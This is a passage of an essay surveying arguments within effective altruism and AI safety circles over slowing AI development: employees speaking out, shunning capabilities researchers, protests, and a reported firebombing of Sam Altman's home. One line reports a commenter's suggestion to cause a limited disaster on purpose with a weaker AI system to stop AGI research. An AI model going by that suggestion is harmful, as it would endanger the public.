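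Ishual and Bagiński argued that employees could oppose the work without resigning. An employee could call a coordinated stop "plan A" and their present job "plan B", for use if plan A failed. They could even tell colleagues that they would race as hard as anyone until the outside world stopped all the companies together. Ishual and Bagiński compared this to nuclear arms control, in which people made it clear that they would support cuts on both sides, although the United States didn't cut its arsenal alone. They feared that employees who said nothing would gradually adapt to the company, and that those who had planned to change it would end up justifying their work only by thinking that somebody worse would otherwise have the job.

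Several employees replied with their views. Leo, an OpenAI researcher and very probably the Leo Gao who had argued with lc at EleutherAI, wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to. One commenter opposed a ban or pause but defended Leo's freedom to express his view.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, refused to call publicly for a ban, which he didn't think was remotely feasible politically. He thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues, and senior managers might come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. He would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, ever made such statements, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was already making them. He asked critics to consider that he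 might simply disagree with them before concluding that he was corrupt.

Soares argued that elected officials notice when companies talk about risk but never ask governments to shut down every AI company, including their own. He thought even 12 respected people inside one company could make that request thinkable there, and eventually make it easier for the chief executive to repeat. He wanted researchers to mention it in a friendly aside, before or after the technical subject they had come to discuss. Nanda replied that a company would probably stop letting such a person speak to the media, as any large firm might. Soares thought the researcher would then do better to leave and say why.

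An example with invented numbers shows how both men's expectations could be reasonable. Suppose ten researchers at a company favour a ban, and each will say so once enough of the others have. The first will speak before anyone else has, the second needs one colleague to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first speaks, the other nine follow in turn. Now suppose the second researcher needs two colleagues instead of one. The first speaks and nobody follows, although the ten have almost the same opinions as before. A dozen statements might therefore start a cascade or achieve nothing, and it is hard to know which without trying.

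Fear could keep those thresholds high. One former OpenAI employee, who had moved from Nanda's view to Soares's, recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at the company, even though there was often nothing concrete to be afraid of. Around 2022, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, OpenAI and DeepMind also began to restrict what staff could publish. Another former OpenAI employee, who still wanted anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, described a large staff of policy, communications and legal people searching papers for unflattering implications. These accounts support both Nanda's claim that speaking out has downsides and Soares's worry that the public hears a filtered version of what researchers think.

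Nanda was more open to trying to persuade people inside the company, through memos or frank comments in channels that everyone there could read. Soares agreed that such efforts were probably even better for a researcher with a low public profile. The two substantially agree on this point, though they differ over a ban. But internal efforts don't help the officials Soares had in mind, who can't read the memos.

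Ishual and Bagiński also asked outsiders to praise employees who spoke up and to be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who joined a company and kept quiet. One commenter called this a threat by proxy. Ishual and Bagiński replied that someone who takes all the pizza at a conference gets dirty looks, and that nobody is owed other people's respect. But the threat of dirty looks is part of what keeps people from taking all the pizza. The call for skepticism was the least friendly part of the proposal, and it works against the rest, because an employee who speaks to avoid suspicion tells a policymaker less than one who speaks freely.

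### Rhetoric, regulators and the military

Critics have also complained that slowdown advocates became more rhetorical and less principled as their cause grew. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related criticism in *Richard Ngo's shortform*. He too wanted AI to develop more slowly, and saw much more disagreement over "vibes and culture" than over substance. Someone replied that there was no evidence that the campaigner whose post Ngo had linked was exaggerating risks to win support, and asked him to discuss the details of their disagreements instead of describing a bad outcome pessimistically. Ngo conceded that he was appealing to intuition, but thought this reasonable in a dispute about culture.

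Leahy and Gabe's use of the word "lying" gives the complaint some support. Grace's essay does not, since she repeatedly says how unsure she is. Nor does Duleba's statement that MIRI would hire only writers who knew how to stick to valid arguments. A slowdown may be a good idea even if some of its supporters argue badly. But people who ask others to be candid at some personal sacrifice have a particular reason to be careful with their own words.

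A more damaging objection, from Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), is that the coalition can't control what governments will do with its message. If activists convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he argues, it will develop AI for the military rather than regulate it to a halt. He says the government has done this with every powerful new technology in the past hundred years, and it will probably employ the same researchers. He believes the movement has made this mistake before, when its warnings about superintelligence inspired entrepreneurs to found the AI companies. In 2013 he asked two rationalist leaders why their campaign wouldn't speed AI up. Both already knew the argument and found it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the campaign's benefits would outweigh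 that risk.

Landau-Taylor adds that the movement has no agreed policy and no way to discipline people who use its name. Campaigners with other concerns, such as misinformation, took over the term "AI safety", and the companies took researchers and money. He also questions whether delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and the government of 2035 may handle AI less well than the government of 2025.

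Grace had already answered a weaker form of this objection. People told her that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules. She replied that breaking a car takes far less understanding than making it run, and that clumsy rules slow things down every day, usually by accident. This is a fair answer to the fear of incompetent regulation, but Landau-Taylor worries about a government that is enthusiastic about AI. A military programme would fund the work, and Grace's clumsy regulators would not be in charge of it.

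A better reply depends on what officials come to believe. Grace points out that a rival's project is no reason to race if the winner will die too, and she used simple game models to argue that racing can be unwise even when the danger is much smaller. MIRI was trying to convey this. But an official who accepts that AI is enormously powerful, and not that it would kill its owners, will want to have it first. Landau-Taylor would have predicted Bessent's refusal to consider a pause.

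Landau-Taylor's argument about delay is weaker. Many people who want more time want it for alignment research, and technical knowledge can accumulate even while institutions decline. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essay, one reader accepted some of his criticisms but expected dangerous AI to cause smaller disasters before it could wipe anyone out. Slower development would give people more time to learn from each disaster. Landau-Taylor sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he gives little weight to how much a few extra years might matter to someone who does.

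## The case for stigma, exclusion and protest

In 2022 an Effective Altruism Forum user called agrippa asked why they kept meeting "so many damned capabilities researchers and AI salespeople" in EA circles. agrippa had thought the community agreed that capabilities research was really bad, and couldn't think of anything worse they could do themselves. They suggested that if any legal conduct apart from sexual misconduct could get a person thrown out of EA spaces, it would be capabilities research.

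agrippa had no quarrel with people who believed that safety research required some capabilities work. The complaint was about ordinary jobs at OpenAI and its competitors, which the community treated as normal. As far as agrippa knew, 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to EAs, was still advertising them.

The argument is that people in EA are supposed to gain status by doing good, so they should lose it by doing serious harm. agrippa thought losing status would change behaviour because EAs care what other EAs think of them. They said they were themselves arguably vegan because the people they most admired cared about animals. They also doubted that the people who made their friends more ethical did so by being endlessly supportive. EAs would probably shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and agrippa thought building advanced AI was worse.

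The lack of argument about capabilities work bothered agrippa as much as the work itself. They guessed that at least a fifth of the community thought ordinary capabilities work was terrible, and would have expected a big fight followed by a truce. Instead, they had just asked someone who sold AI about the ethics of the job and got a shrug. agrippa partly blamed the community's norm of being charitable to people one meets.

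### Pledges and conditional shunning

agrippa also suggested something between welcoming everyone and shunning everyone. They ran a crypto venture group whose members had committed themselves to giving EA causes everything they made beyond $2 million after tax. The members made this commitment before they had the money, and didn't expect anyone to trust their motives without it. agrippa wanted capabilities researchers to make similarly specific pledges, with the threat of shunning for those who didn't.

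agrippa admitted that it was less obvious what an AI researcher should pledge. A researcher might promise to move to safety work within three years, or to resign if the company dropped a particular safeguard. But friends can check a donation more easily than they can check whether a new job with "safety" in its title keeps the promise. Pledges would still be useful against one common defence, because someone who says he is only learning skills for later should be able to say when later is.

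Ngo gave a version of that defence. He was unsure how harmful pure capabilities work was, but thought it could be among the most directly harmful things a person did and also among the most valuable ways to gain skills. Until people could learn as much by doing alignment research, he preferred the existing norms to ostracism. agrippa wanted to know how many people who did capabilities work to gain skills ever moved on to safety work, and had the impression that most didn't.

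In agrippa's summary, Ngo accepts five more capabilities researchers for each safety researcher gained. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, as in the earlier illustration, five more people add 0.05% to the first field and one more adds 1% to the second, which looks like a good trade. But if only one in fifty ever switches to safety, and only 1,000 capabilities researchers really matter, fifty more people add 5% to capabilities for the same 1% gain in safety. Both calculations assume that these people would not have done capabilities work if EAs had disapproved of it. Many probably would have, so shunning them would prevent less harm than the figures suggest.

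Other commenters thought ostracism would backfire because capabilities researchers far outnumbered safety people and might turn against alignment work. agrippa replied that nobody would use this argument to defend the status of young-earth creationists, who are also numerous, and that what mattered was status among EAs. One commenter pointed out that leading machine learning researchers had their own social circles and might not think EAs especially smart or cool. This limits agrippa's proposal but doesn't refute it, because disapproval from EAs could still influence an EA who is considering an offer from OpenAI, even if it means nothing to other researchers there.

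Another commenter was "enormously glad" that safety-conscious people worked inside the companies, where they had set up safety teams, and feared that less careful staff would replace them if they left. agrippa agreed that insiders seemed useful, but found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning researcher on the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce nuclear risk. The case for having safety-conscious insiders is a better defense of safety team members than of AI salespeople, whom nobody in the discussion credited with making anything safer.

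### Who would be shunned

When someone asked Ngo for his thoughts four years later, he replied that agrippa had been "significantly closer to the correct position" than he had. But he thought that both of them should first have asked what they meant by alignment research and capabilities research. He asked how one could be extremely good and the other extremely bad if the two were so similar that nobody could draw a clear line between them.

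He had begun to work on this question in *Defining alignment research* (2024), which argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" mainly describe AI systems and are confusing as labels for research. He had already raised the political difficulty in *richard_ngo's Quick takes* (2020), a running thread he was still adding to in 2023. There he wrote that the distinction could help one person choose a project but was too fragile to organise a society around. He argued that if alignment researchers had to show that their work did nothing for capabilities, they would never get anything done, just as nobody could develop renewable energy without emitting some carbon.

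This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to shun a whole field, since even safety people disagree about who belongs in which field. It is less serious for agrippa's original complaint, because someone who sells a chatbot to businesses isn't near the line, wherever it is drawn. A community could also judge what people do instead of what they call it. In 2023, one of Ngo's critics proposed such a test, under which researchers would think together about alignment but train no large models until most of them agreed on a design.

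Exclusion may also have become less practical since 2022. Ngo now describes Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of EA, and finds it very plausible that the rest of the movement will mainly become a recruiting pipeline for the company. He thinks this is mostly bad. If he is right, shunning people for working at an AI company would mean shunning many of EA's own leaders and donors.

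### Miller's forecast of a moral backlash

agrippa wanted disapproval from one small community. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, considered what would happen if the whole public disapproved. He entered *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) in an Open Philanthropy contest on whether AGI would arrive by 2043, and argued that most forecasts overlooked the possibility that people would come to see AI research as evil. The essay takes no position on whether that would be good.

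Miller expected the backlash to grow out of ordinary grievances, such as lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence by criminals or terrorists who use it. White-collar workers might lose their jobs first, and they are educated, politically active and good at spreading moral judgements online. The public had also watched films about dangerous machines for generations, so campaigners would only need to connect an old fear to current events.

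Miller thought disgrace would slow AI research by driving away workers, investors and suppliers. He expected talented researchers to leave because they were used to being admired, which made them unusually vulnerable to stigma, and because they could find other well-paid work in fields such as cybersecurity or games. Investors would treat AI as they treat tobacco or weapons. Suppliers would fear guilt by association, so a company might struggle to find lawyers, bankers or even caterers. Moral disgust would also make laws possible. Governments were able to agree to ban chemical weapons after the public had seen what mustard gas did in the First World War, and Miller thought a worldwide ban on AGI research was probably impossible without a similar reaction.

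Miller predicts that spouses would divorce AI researchers, landlords would refuse to rent to them and clergy would turn them away, which is hard to take literally. In the comments, he cited behaviour genetics and research on sex differences as fields that stigma had held back. A commenter replied that these were niche subjects with little money behind them, and that even there the campaigns had produced nothing like the disgrace he envisaged for AI. The commenter also expected the AI industry to have too many reasonable-looking companies and useful products for the public to condemn all of it.

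Public opinion has since moved part of the way towards what Miller forecast would happen by 2043. Transformer cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which voters' views of AI were, on balance, more negative than their views of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. But the industry still attracts money. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million to support it. Miller's argument also requires people to shun the researchers who build AI, which doesn't necessarily follow from disliking the technology.

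Miller later went beyond forecasting and called on people who feared AGI to have the courage to stigmatise those building it. He wanted to spare developers of safe, narrow tools, and wished for better words to distinguish them from people "trying to build a Sand God". One reader agreed that the conflict was moral as well as technical, but was willing to condemn only groups, not individuals. Another thought a boycott would suit most people better, because AI developers mix mostly with other developers and would hardly notice if strangers ostracised them. When Miller made the case to conservatives, a third warned that liberals might start to defend AI just because he had presented it as a liberal project.

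### Elmore's case for pressure from outside

Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and later founded PauseAI's American branch, wanted to mobilise the public without waiting for people to find AI researchers disgusting. She made her case in September 2023, during the week of posts listed in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. She supported an indefinite global pause on the most advanced models, and wanted companies to have to prove that their products were safe, rather than others having to prove that they were dangerous.

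Elmore divided campaigning into an inside game, played within the institutions one wants to change, and an outside game that puts pressure on them. She thought people working on AI safety had played almost entirely the inside game because the public regarded the subject as science fiction until ChatGPT. By 2023, polls found that 51% to 61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research. Few people were trying to turn that support into political pressure, so she expected even a small effort to achieve a lot.

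She also thought outside pressure would strengthen the insiders. ARC, a nonprofit that tested companies' models for dangerous abilities, had to worry that the companies would withdraw access. If the public were angry enough, the companies might beg ARC to test their models. Working inside had a disadvantage that insiders tended to overlook. Most people don't understand why anyone would help build a dangerous technology to protect them from it, and they may conclude that the danger is exaggerated or that the insider is insincere.

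Elmore's best evidence comes from animal welfare, where she had worked. The Good Food Institute celebrated when Tyson Foods, a meat producer, invested in a company growing meat without animals, while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. Tyson evidently didn't hold one group's conduct against the other. This is a good answer to Alexander's fear that open hostility would end the alliance with the AI companies, but the cases differ. The Good Food Institute doesn't need Tyson's permission to do its work, whereas many safety researchers need access to an AI company's models. Tyson can also easily tell its friends from its critics, which is harder for an AI company whose friends and critics have the same funders and go to the same parties.

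Another participant in the debate week predicted that public pressure would make the companies spend their effort on looking good instead of doing good. Elmore hoped that concern for their image would lead them to adopt stronger safety measures. Which of them is right probably depends on whether outsiders can check the measures. Elmore worried more about politics. She wrote that if Donald Trump called for a pause, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. She saw little anyone could do about this beyond building a varied coalition, and thought AI would become a partisan issue whatever she did.

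Her view of EA hardened. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she tells its members that they are the hardest people to convince because they are the most invested in a "broken narrative", for example that Anthropic wishes it didn't have to build AI. She no longer expects to change their minds by argument, and thinks they will agree with her when a pause becomes more popular. This resembles agrippa's theory that people follow the opinions around them, but Elmore has given up on changing those opinions from within EA.

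### Ngo's warning about activism

Ngo replied to the pause debate in September 2023 by imagining two futures for the safety community. In the first, it becomes the place where the smartest young machine learning researchers go to talk about the newest models. They absorb the basic ideas of alignment while building demonstrations. When the public demands regulation, the community has plenty of competent people ready to staff the new institutions.

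In the second, AI safety comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away many of those who know most about the technology. Members tell visiting researchers that they are "worse than Hitler", as someone had told a friend of Ngo's, and treat anyone who isn't depressed as unserious. They obstruct useful alignment work because it might also speed up AI, just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. They care more about making a statement than about the details, so the regulations they win are full of loopholes.

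Ngo said he had exaggerated both futures. He thought public advocacy could be valuable, but feared that campaigning for a pause would push the community towards the second future. He asked campaigners to look for ways to limit the damage. He worked at OpenAI at the time, and added a disclosure after another user suggested it. That user recalled growing fonder of advertising while working at Google, and more cynical again after leaving.

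Tyler Johnston thought the argument would work just as well in reverse. The friendly research community might make slow progress on alignment while drawing more talent into capabilities work, and the activist movement might win legislation, international cooperation and huge sums for research, as environmentalists had for clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at getting money for renewables. But he thought money would help alignment less, because a lack of funding was less of an obstacle there and nobody had clear measures of progress.

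Elmore objected that Ngo made the first future sound better partly because it sounded more fun and was more or less his job. She thought advocacy could be fun too. Nick Laing, who was reluctant to pay for ChatGPT, asked why Ngo listed such reluctance as a symptom of decline when several people credited OpenAI with starting the race. Ngo answered that one subscription makes no difference to OpenAI's finances, so refusing to pay is mainly a way to display virtue. He added that safety people who avoid the best AI tools will understand AI less well. Laing said the environmentalists he knew who didn't fly rarely mentioned it, but that it protected them from the charge of hypocrisy when somebody challenged them.

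A week later, Ngo gave an example of what he feared. Someone had argued that research into how models work internally might only help companies present their products as safe. Remmelt, another forum user, defended that concern and told Ngo to take it especially seriously because he worked at an AI company. Ryan Carey rejected the choice between two cultures, arguing that people could accept the true things activists said and ignore the rest.

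Carey's answer seems right about beliefs, but a movement's atmosphere also depends on whom it attracts, and no individual controls that. The abuse of Ngo's friend shows the harm that contempt for researchers can do. It is weaker evidence about the effects of campaigning for a pause, which doesn't require anyone to insult a researcher.

### What protesters did and how companies responded

The first protests were small. In May 2023 students picketed a talk by Sam Altman at University College London, and others picketed Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Kahn (2023) reports in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* that the students wanted OpenAI to abandon AGI until scientists knew how to make it safe, and pointed out that Altman himself had said the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Kahn reports no reply from either company. Researchers from Google DeepMind,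 OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint proposal that week for testing models for dangerous abilities, but they must have started writing it long before the pickets.

PauseAI, which the EA Forum's *PauseAI* page says advocates a global moratorium on AI development, became the main organiser of lawful protests. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* credits Elmore with two protests in 2023, one against Meta's open release of its language models and one before the British government's AI summit. The Meta protest took place at the company's San Francisco building on 29 September. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, jacobjacob calls it a protest against "irreversible proliferation", since a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta released more open models the following year.

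Elmore has said that PauseAI's protests are often tiny because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michaël Trazzi found a short one he attended frustrating. He thought protesters had to come every day and be "actually annoying" to put any pressure on a company. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, while others fasted elsewhere, including outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the strikers addressed the companies directly, whereas climate activists who fasted had usually made demands of governments. Trazzi took the media and online attention he received as a sign of public support, although people also pay attention to things they find strange. Transformer's account includes no response from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

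PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, but Stop AI, a separate group that wants to prevent superintelligence, blockaded OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Supporters of civil disobedience see an arrest as publicity, as suffragettes and civil rights campaigners did. The only reaction by OpenAI that Transformer describes is a lockdown of its San Francisco offices in late 2025, in response to a threat allegedly made by a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

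In March 2026 Trazzi organised Stop the AI Race, a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Elmore and Soares spoke. The article describes the protesters' demands as hedged, citing the demand that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does. It mentions no response from Anthropic.

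That demand partly answers Alexander's objection that shame would slow the careful companies and leave AI development to careless ones. A company that promises to stop only if its rivals stop doesn't fall behind them by promising. But a company could also make that promise easily, confident that its rivals would never stop. The conditions also make a poor slogan. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would bring hundreds of people to a protest, but rich technologists' talk of extinction wouldn't.

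The writer Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement would be a mistake. He argues that AI safety's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both by associating serious organisations with apparent crackpots. Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that violence in particular can make the radical flank effect negative. She cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, as a positive case. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with attracting attention that helped moderate groups win policy changes.

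### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, between 3 and 4 a.m., someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier in the year he had written online about the existential risk from AI. Within two days police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house, then released them during the investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. Transformer's account is from the same month and reports no verdict.

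The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a fictional war against thinking machines. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

If the reports are accurate, a man who had spent time around a nonviolent group later attacked someone, so a group's rule against illegal acts doesn't restrain everybody who reads its messages. The reports don't show that protest made him violent. He could have learned about extinction risk from books, the news or AI executives, who have warned of it themselves. One case also can't show whether campaigns produce more attackers than there would otherwise be. Transformer argues that decades of climate activism, with equally frightening messages, have not led to comparable violence against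 oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The suspect had at least some contact with such an organisation, though posting on a chat server involves much less than taking part in a campaign.

The attack is more troubling for advocates of stigma than for people who hold signs outside an office. Miller rejected violence, which he thought almost always damages a cause because activists lose their moral superiority. But he also imagined a public that saw AI researchers as no more reputable than mass murderers. Some people think force against mass murderers is justified, so the comparison gives them an excuse for violence that a demand for all companies to pause together does not.

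Some safety organisations already police such language. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement. Clips had emerged in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the companies' offices and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the risk.

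## Whether effective altruism discourages open disagreement with powerful groups

In a post proposing to talk AGI researchers into stopping, lc complained that this sort of thinking was "quasi-taboo" among the people most worried about AI. Readers disagreed about whether that was true.

One reader replied that the idea wasn't taboo. They had discussed it on and off for five years with various people, who took it seriously even when they disagreed. Another said it did seem taboo to them, but found it hard to say how. When they tried to think about the idea, they felt inhibited, much as they had very early in the Covid pandemic when a shop clerk asked why they were buying so many canned goods. They suspected a "social flinch". A third had always thought the idea obvious and was surprised that anyone felt inhibited about it.

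The strongest claim came from agrippa, who also wanted EAs to shun capabilities researchers. In a comment collected in *All of agrippa's Comments + Replies*, agrippa wrote that tolerance of people involved with the status quo, and fear of "making enemies of powerful groups", were core to EA culture. Agrippa thought EAs strongly enforced this norm but hardly ever acknowledged it, citing Byrnes's comment about treating researchers as future allies as an example.

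lc then withdrew the word. The subject wasn't actually taboo, lc wrote, but bringing it up had met with a lot of "weird resistance". Someone else thought "taboo" was a bit strong but had immediately known what lc meant.

Byrnes is an odd example of someone enforcing an unspoken rule, because he stated his advice openly, gave reasons and said when it didn't apply. But his was the top comment, and a newcomer could have learned from it that calling capabilities researchers enemies is frowned upon, and never thought about the reasons. Perhaps as a joke, agrippa also applied Byrnes's reasoning to the movement's name, suggesting that if making researchers slightly more defensive is so harmful, the movement should call itself "Different Altruism", since "effective" implies that everyone else is doing altruism badly. EAs have accepted that insult to other charities for years. If they are more careful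 about insulting AI companies, the reason may be the companies' power, as agrippa thought, or that EAs need AI researchers to change course and don't need much from most charities.

### Four things a taboo could be

People in the thread could have meant at least four things by "taboo". The subject might be banned. Raising it might be allowed but make a person look cranky or disloyal, and so lose them friends or jobs. Effective altruists might have judged that confrontation doesn't work. Or they might object only to individuals who act without consulting anybody.

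Readers were free to discuss asking people to change jobs. Moderators did not delete lc's post or punish its author, as they would have under a ban, and the post collected nearly 650 karma, the net score from readers' votes. Several people asked to join any organisation that came out of it, one offered help with public relations, and somebody circulated a spreadsheet for volunteers. Another commenter made a more extreme proposal, suggesting that a limited disaster, caused on purpose with a weaker AI system, might create the political will to stop AGI research.

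Opposition based on tactical judgement should change when the facts or the tactics do, and some of it did. The reader who denied that there was a taboo had dropped years of opposition partly because they came to expect AGI sooner. Another commenter explained that people working on AI policy hoped to become the experts governments would call in a crisis, when officials accept drastic advice, as they did with Covid lockdowns. Officials might trust them less if they had been causing trouble with a grassroots campaign. The commenter thought this might be why so few people had explored lc's strategy.

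Some people disagreed with lc about the danger. One reader thought most possible futures with superintelligence fell somewhere between wonderful and catastrophic, and said this was a valid reason not to want to contain AI research. Someone could hold that view without fearing DeepMind.

But people can give tactical reasons sincerely and still find them persuasive because the conclusion is comfortable. One way to check is to see whether they hold other plans to the same standard, and Grace thought they didn't. People were clearly willing to discuss slowing AI down with her, since she had heard many reasons against trying it over many months of conversations. Yet in technical alignment, she wrote, "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", while the difficulties of a slowdown tended to put people off.

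This double standard is better evidence of a bias than of a taboo. Many safety people were trained in mathematics or programming and may have preferred problems they knew how to work on. A reader of Grace's essay on the EA Forum suspected that the name "alignment community" also contributed by making alignment the default solution. Either could explain why people neglected the idea of slowing down AI, even if nobody was afraid to mention it.

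A social penalty for disagreeing is harder to detect, because the people it deters say nothing. The best evidence would come from comparing what the same people say in private and in public, or from following the careers of those who spoke out. The thread has only hints. One reader noticed that most people seemed to agree with lc, and wondered if the consensus against the idea was real or everyone had just been signalling. If most members of a group like an idea but each thinks the others don't, they can all keep quiet without anyone enforcing a rule. Leahy and Gabe later complained that people told them in private that they wanted AGI development to stop, which fits this explanation.

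lc's 650 karma is compatible with it too. Voting is anonymous, so a high score shows that readers liked the post or thought it worth discussing, but not that they would have been comfortable making the same argument to a friend at OpenAI.

### The rule against acting alone

The reader who denied the taboo still didn't want "lone wolves" to approach researchers. They were thinking of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group tends to take a risky step on everyone's behalf. That person may mean well, but has probably overestimated the benefits the most.

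The problem gets worse as the number of people who could act grows. Suppose a protest would do harm, and each person who could organise it has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. With one such person, the protest has a 10% chance of happening. With ten who judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with thirty it is about 96%, even though each person is no more likely to be wrong.

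If the ten people compare their opinions first and go ahead only when at least six are in favour, the chance of the harmful protest falls below one in 5,000. Giving everyone a veto, however, makes the group too cautious. If the protest would help and each of the ten has a 90% chance of recognising this, all ten will agree only about 35% of the time, so a community that always requires unanimity will miss about two thirds of its good opportunities. Voting also helps less if the voters make the same mistakes, as friends who read the same blogs may.

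The curse is therefore a reason to talk before acting, because people can't find out what most of the group thinks if nobody feels able to say it. The reader who had always found lc's idea obvious made roughly the right distinction. They felt somewhat inhibited about acting on it alone, because a bad attempt could make coordination harder for everyone, but not about discussing how to limit the damage.

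The same reasoning applies to the people building AI. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system, the company most confident that its system is safe will probably build it first. One forum user argued that others underestimated how much the unilateralist's curse drives AI progress, because better algorithms were putting powerful models within reach of small groups as well as large companies. An EA who tells a protester to consult the community first should want the founder of an AI company to do the same, especially since a company probably can't undo its contribution to a race.

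On 30 April 2023, a LessWrong user called Percy asked readers for support and ideas for a week of picketing near OpenAI's headquarters. The post has a score of −21, while only three of fifty consecutive posts from those few days have negative scores. Other posts about risk from AI scored higher, including a proposal for regulation through safety standards (19) and a debate between Leahy and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind (96).

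Percy's post may have scored low because readers disliked protest, because they disliked one person asking strangers to join a campaign, or because they thought the post was bad. lc's post did far better, but it called for an institution and didn't ask anyone to stand outside an office. Telling these explanations apart would require posts of similar quality that differed only in how confrontational their plans were.

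Votes also don't come with reasons. In a discussion of taboos in EA, agrippa asked someone who had downvoted a comment to explain why. Another user could only guess that some readers might consider the comment a "thermonuclear idea". If so, they may have been trying to prevent a dangerous act rather than protect a powerful group, but other users can't tell which from a downvote alone.

### Friends, employers and funders

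People in EA have plenty of personal reasons to avoid a quarrel with the AI companies. It is awkward to tell someone you know socially that their job may kill everyone. Some people in EA have even shared a house with people at the companies, as Open Philanthropy disclosed with its 2017 grant to OpenAI. agrippa wrote their complaint about capabilities researchers after meeting yet another one, who was a guest at an EA fellowship run by the crypto exchange FTX.

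Ties like these give people a motive to stay silent, but they don't prove that anyone did. Stronger evidence would include an account from someone who withheld a criticism and later explained why, or a case in which a funder rejected an applicant for criticising an AI company.

lc's thread contains some evidence against the idea that funders suppressed the subject. One commenter urged lc to enter the proposal in an ideas competition run by the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic fund, although the deadline had passed. Another was confident that the fund would consider it anyway if someone it respected pointed it out, and offered to do that. Neither seemed to expect a major EA funder to punish lc for wanting to stop AGI research. However, the offer also suggests that it helped to know the right people, and someone who depends on introductions has a reason not to annoy those who can make them.

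agrippa had complained about funders before, over the EA Hotel, where they had lived for seven months. They thought that many people "in the know" had doubts about the hotel and had said too little about them, and that it was no fun for an organisation to be "silently blackballed". Someone from another small organisation agreed that grantmakers should say more, but thought they kept quiet because such conversations were difficult and they had very little time. So reticence in EA doesn't protect only the powerful. Funders also avoided telling a small project what they thought of it, which suggests a more general dislike of awkward conversations.

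agrippa also thought most LessWrong users would rather not publicise "a few broken eggs" if it meant ostracising a group that might save the world. They were responding to a critical post that concerned MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. A LessWrong administrator who had once worked at MIRI replied that they had read a draft and encouraged the author to publish it. In this case, someone with close ties to the organisation had helped its critic.

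Other critics were more afraid. A group of EAs who published a long critique of the movement on the EA Forum wrote that there were "powerful barriers" to deep criticism, and that they were anonymous for a reason. Readers can't tell whether anyone would have punished them. But people who expect punishment may keep quiet even if they are wrong, and those without the time to write a long anonymous critique may never say anything.

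An employment contract can limit what people say more directly, by forbidding them to discuss certain subjects. One LessWrong moderator suggested that users list their non-disclosure agreements on their profiles, with a rough description of what each one covered, so that others would be less likely to mistake their silence for agreement.

Careers advice may have discouraged open disagreement more subtly, even if 80,000 Hours didn't intend it. A commenter on lc's post noted that 80,000 Hours ranked technical AI research above AI governance as a way to have an impact, though it also gave a lot of weight to personal fit. Technical safety researchers are more likely than policy researchers to want access to an AI company's models, or a job there, so they have more reason to stay on good terms with it. But the people most eager to do technical work may already have been the least interested in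 politics.

### From a shrug to "traitor"

agrippa recalled in *agrippa's Shortform* that a question about the ethics of selling AI met with indifference in 2022. The idea of slowing AI down became respectable quite quickly after that. A later reviewer of lc's post called it "blindingly obvious" and thought the idea had been outside the Overton window for too long. The reviewer credited Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME magazine with making the idea acceptable to discuss, but noted that lc had raised it earlier. One reader of Grace's essay had found Alexander's arguments against a campaign really convincing until Grace answered them.

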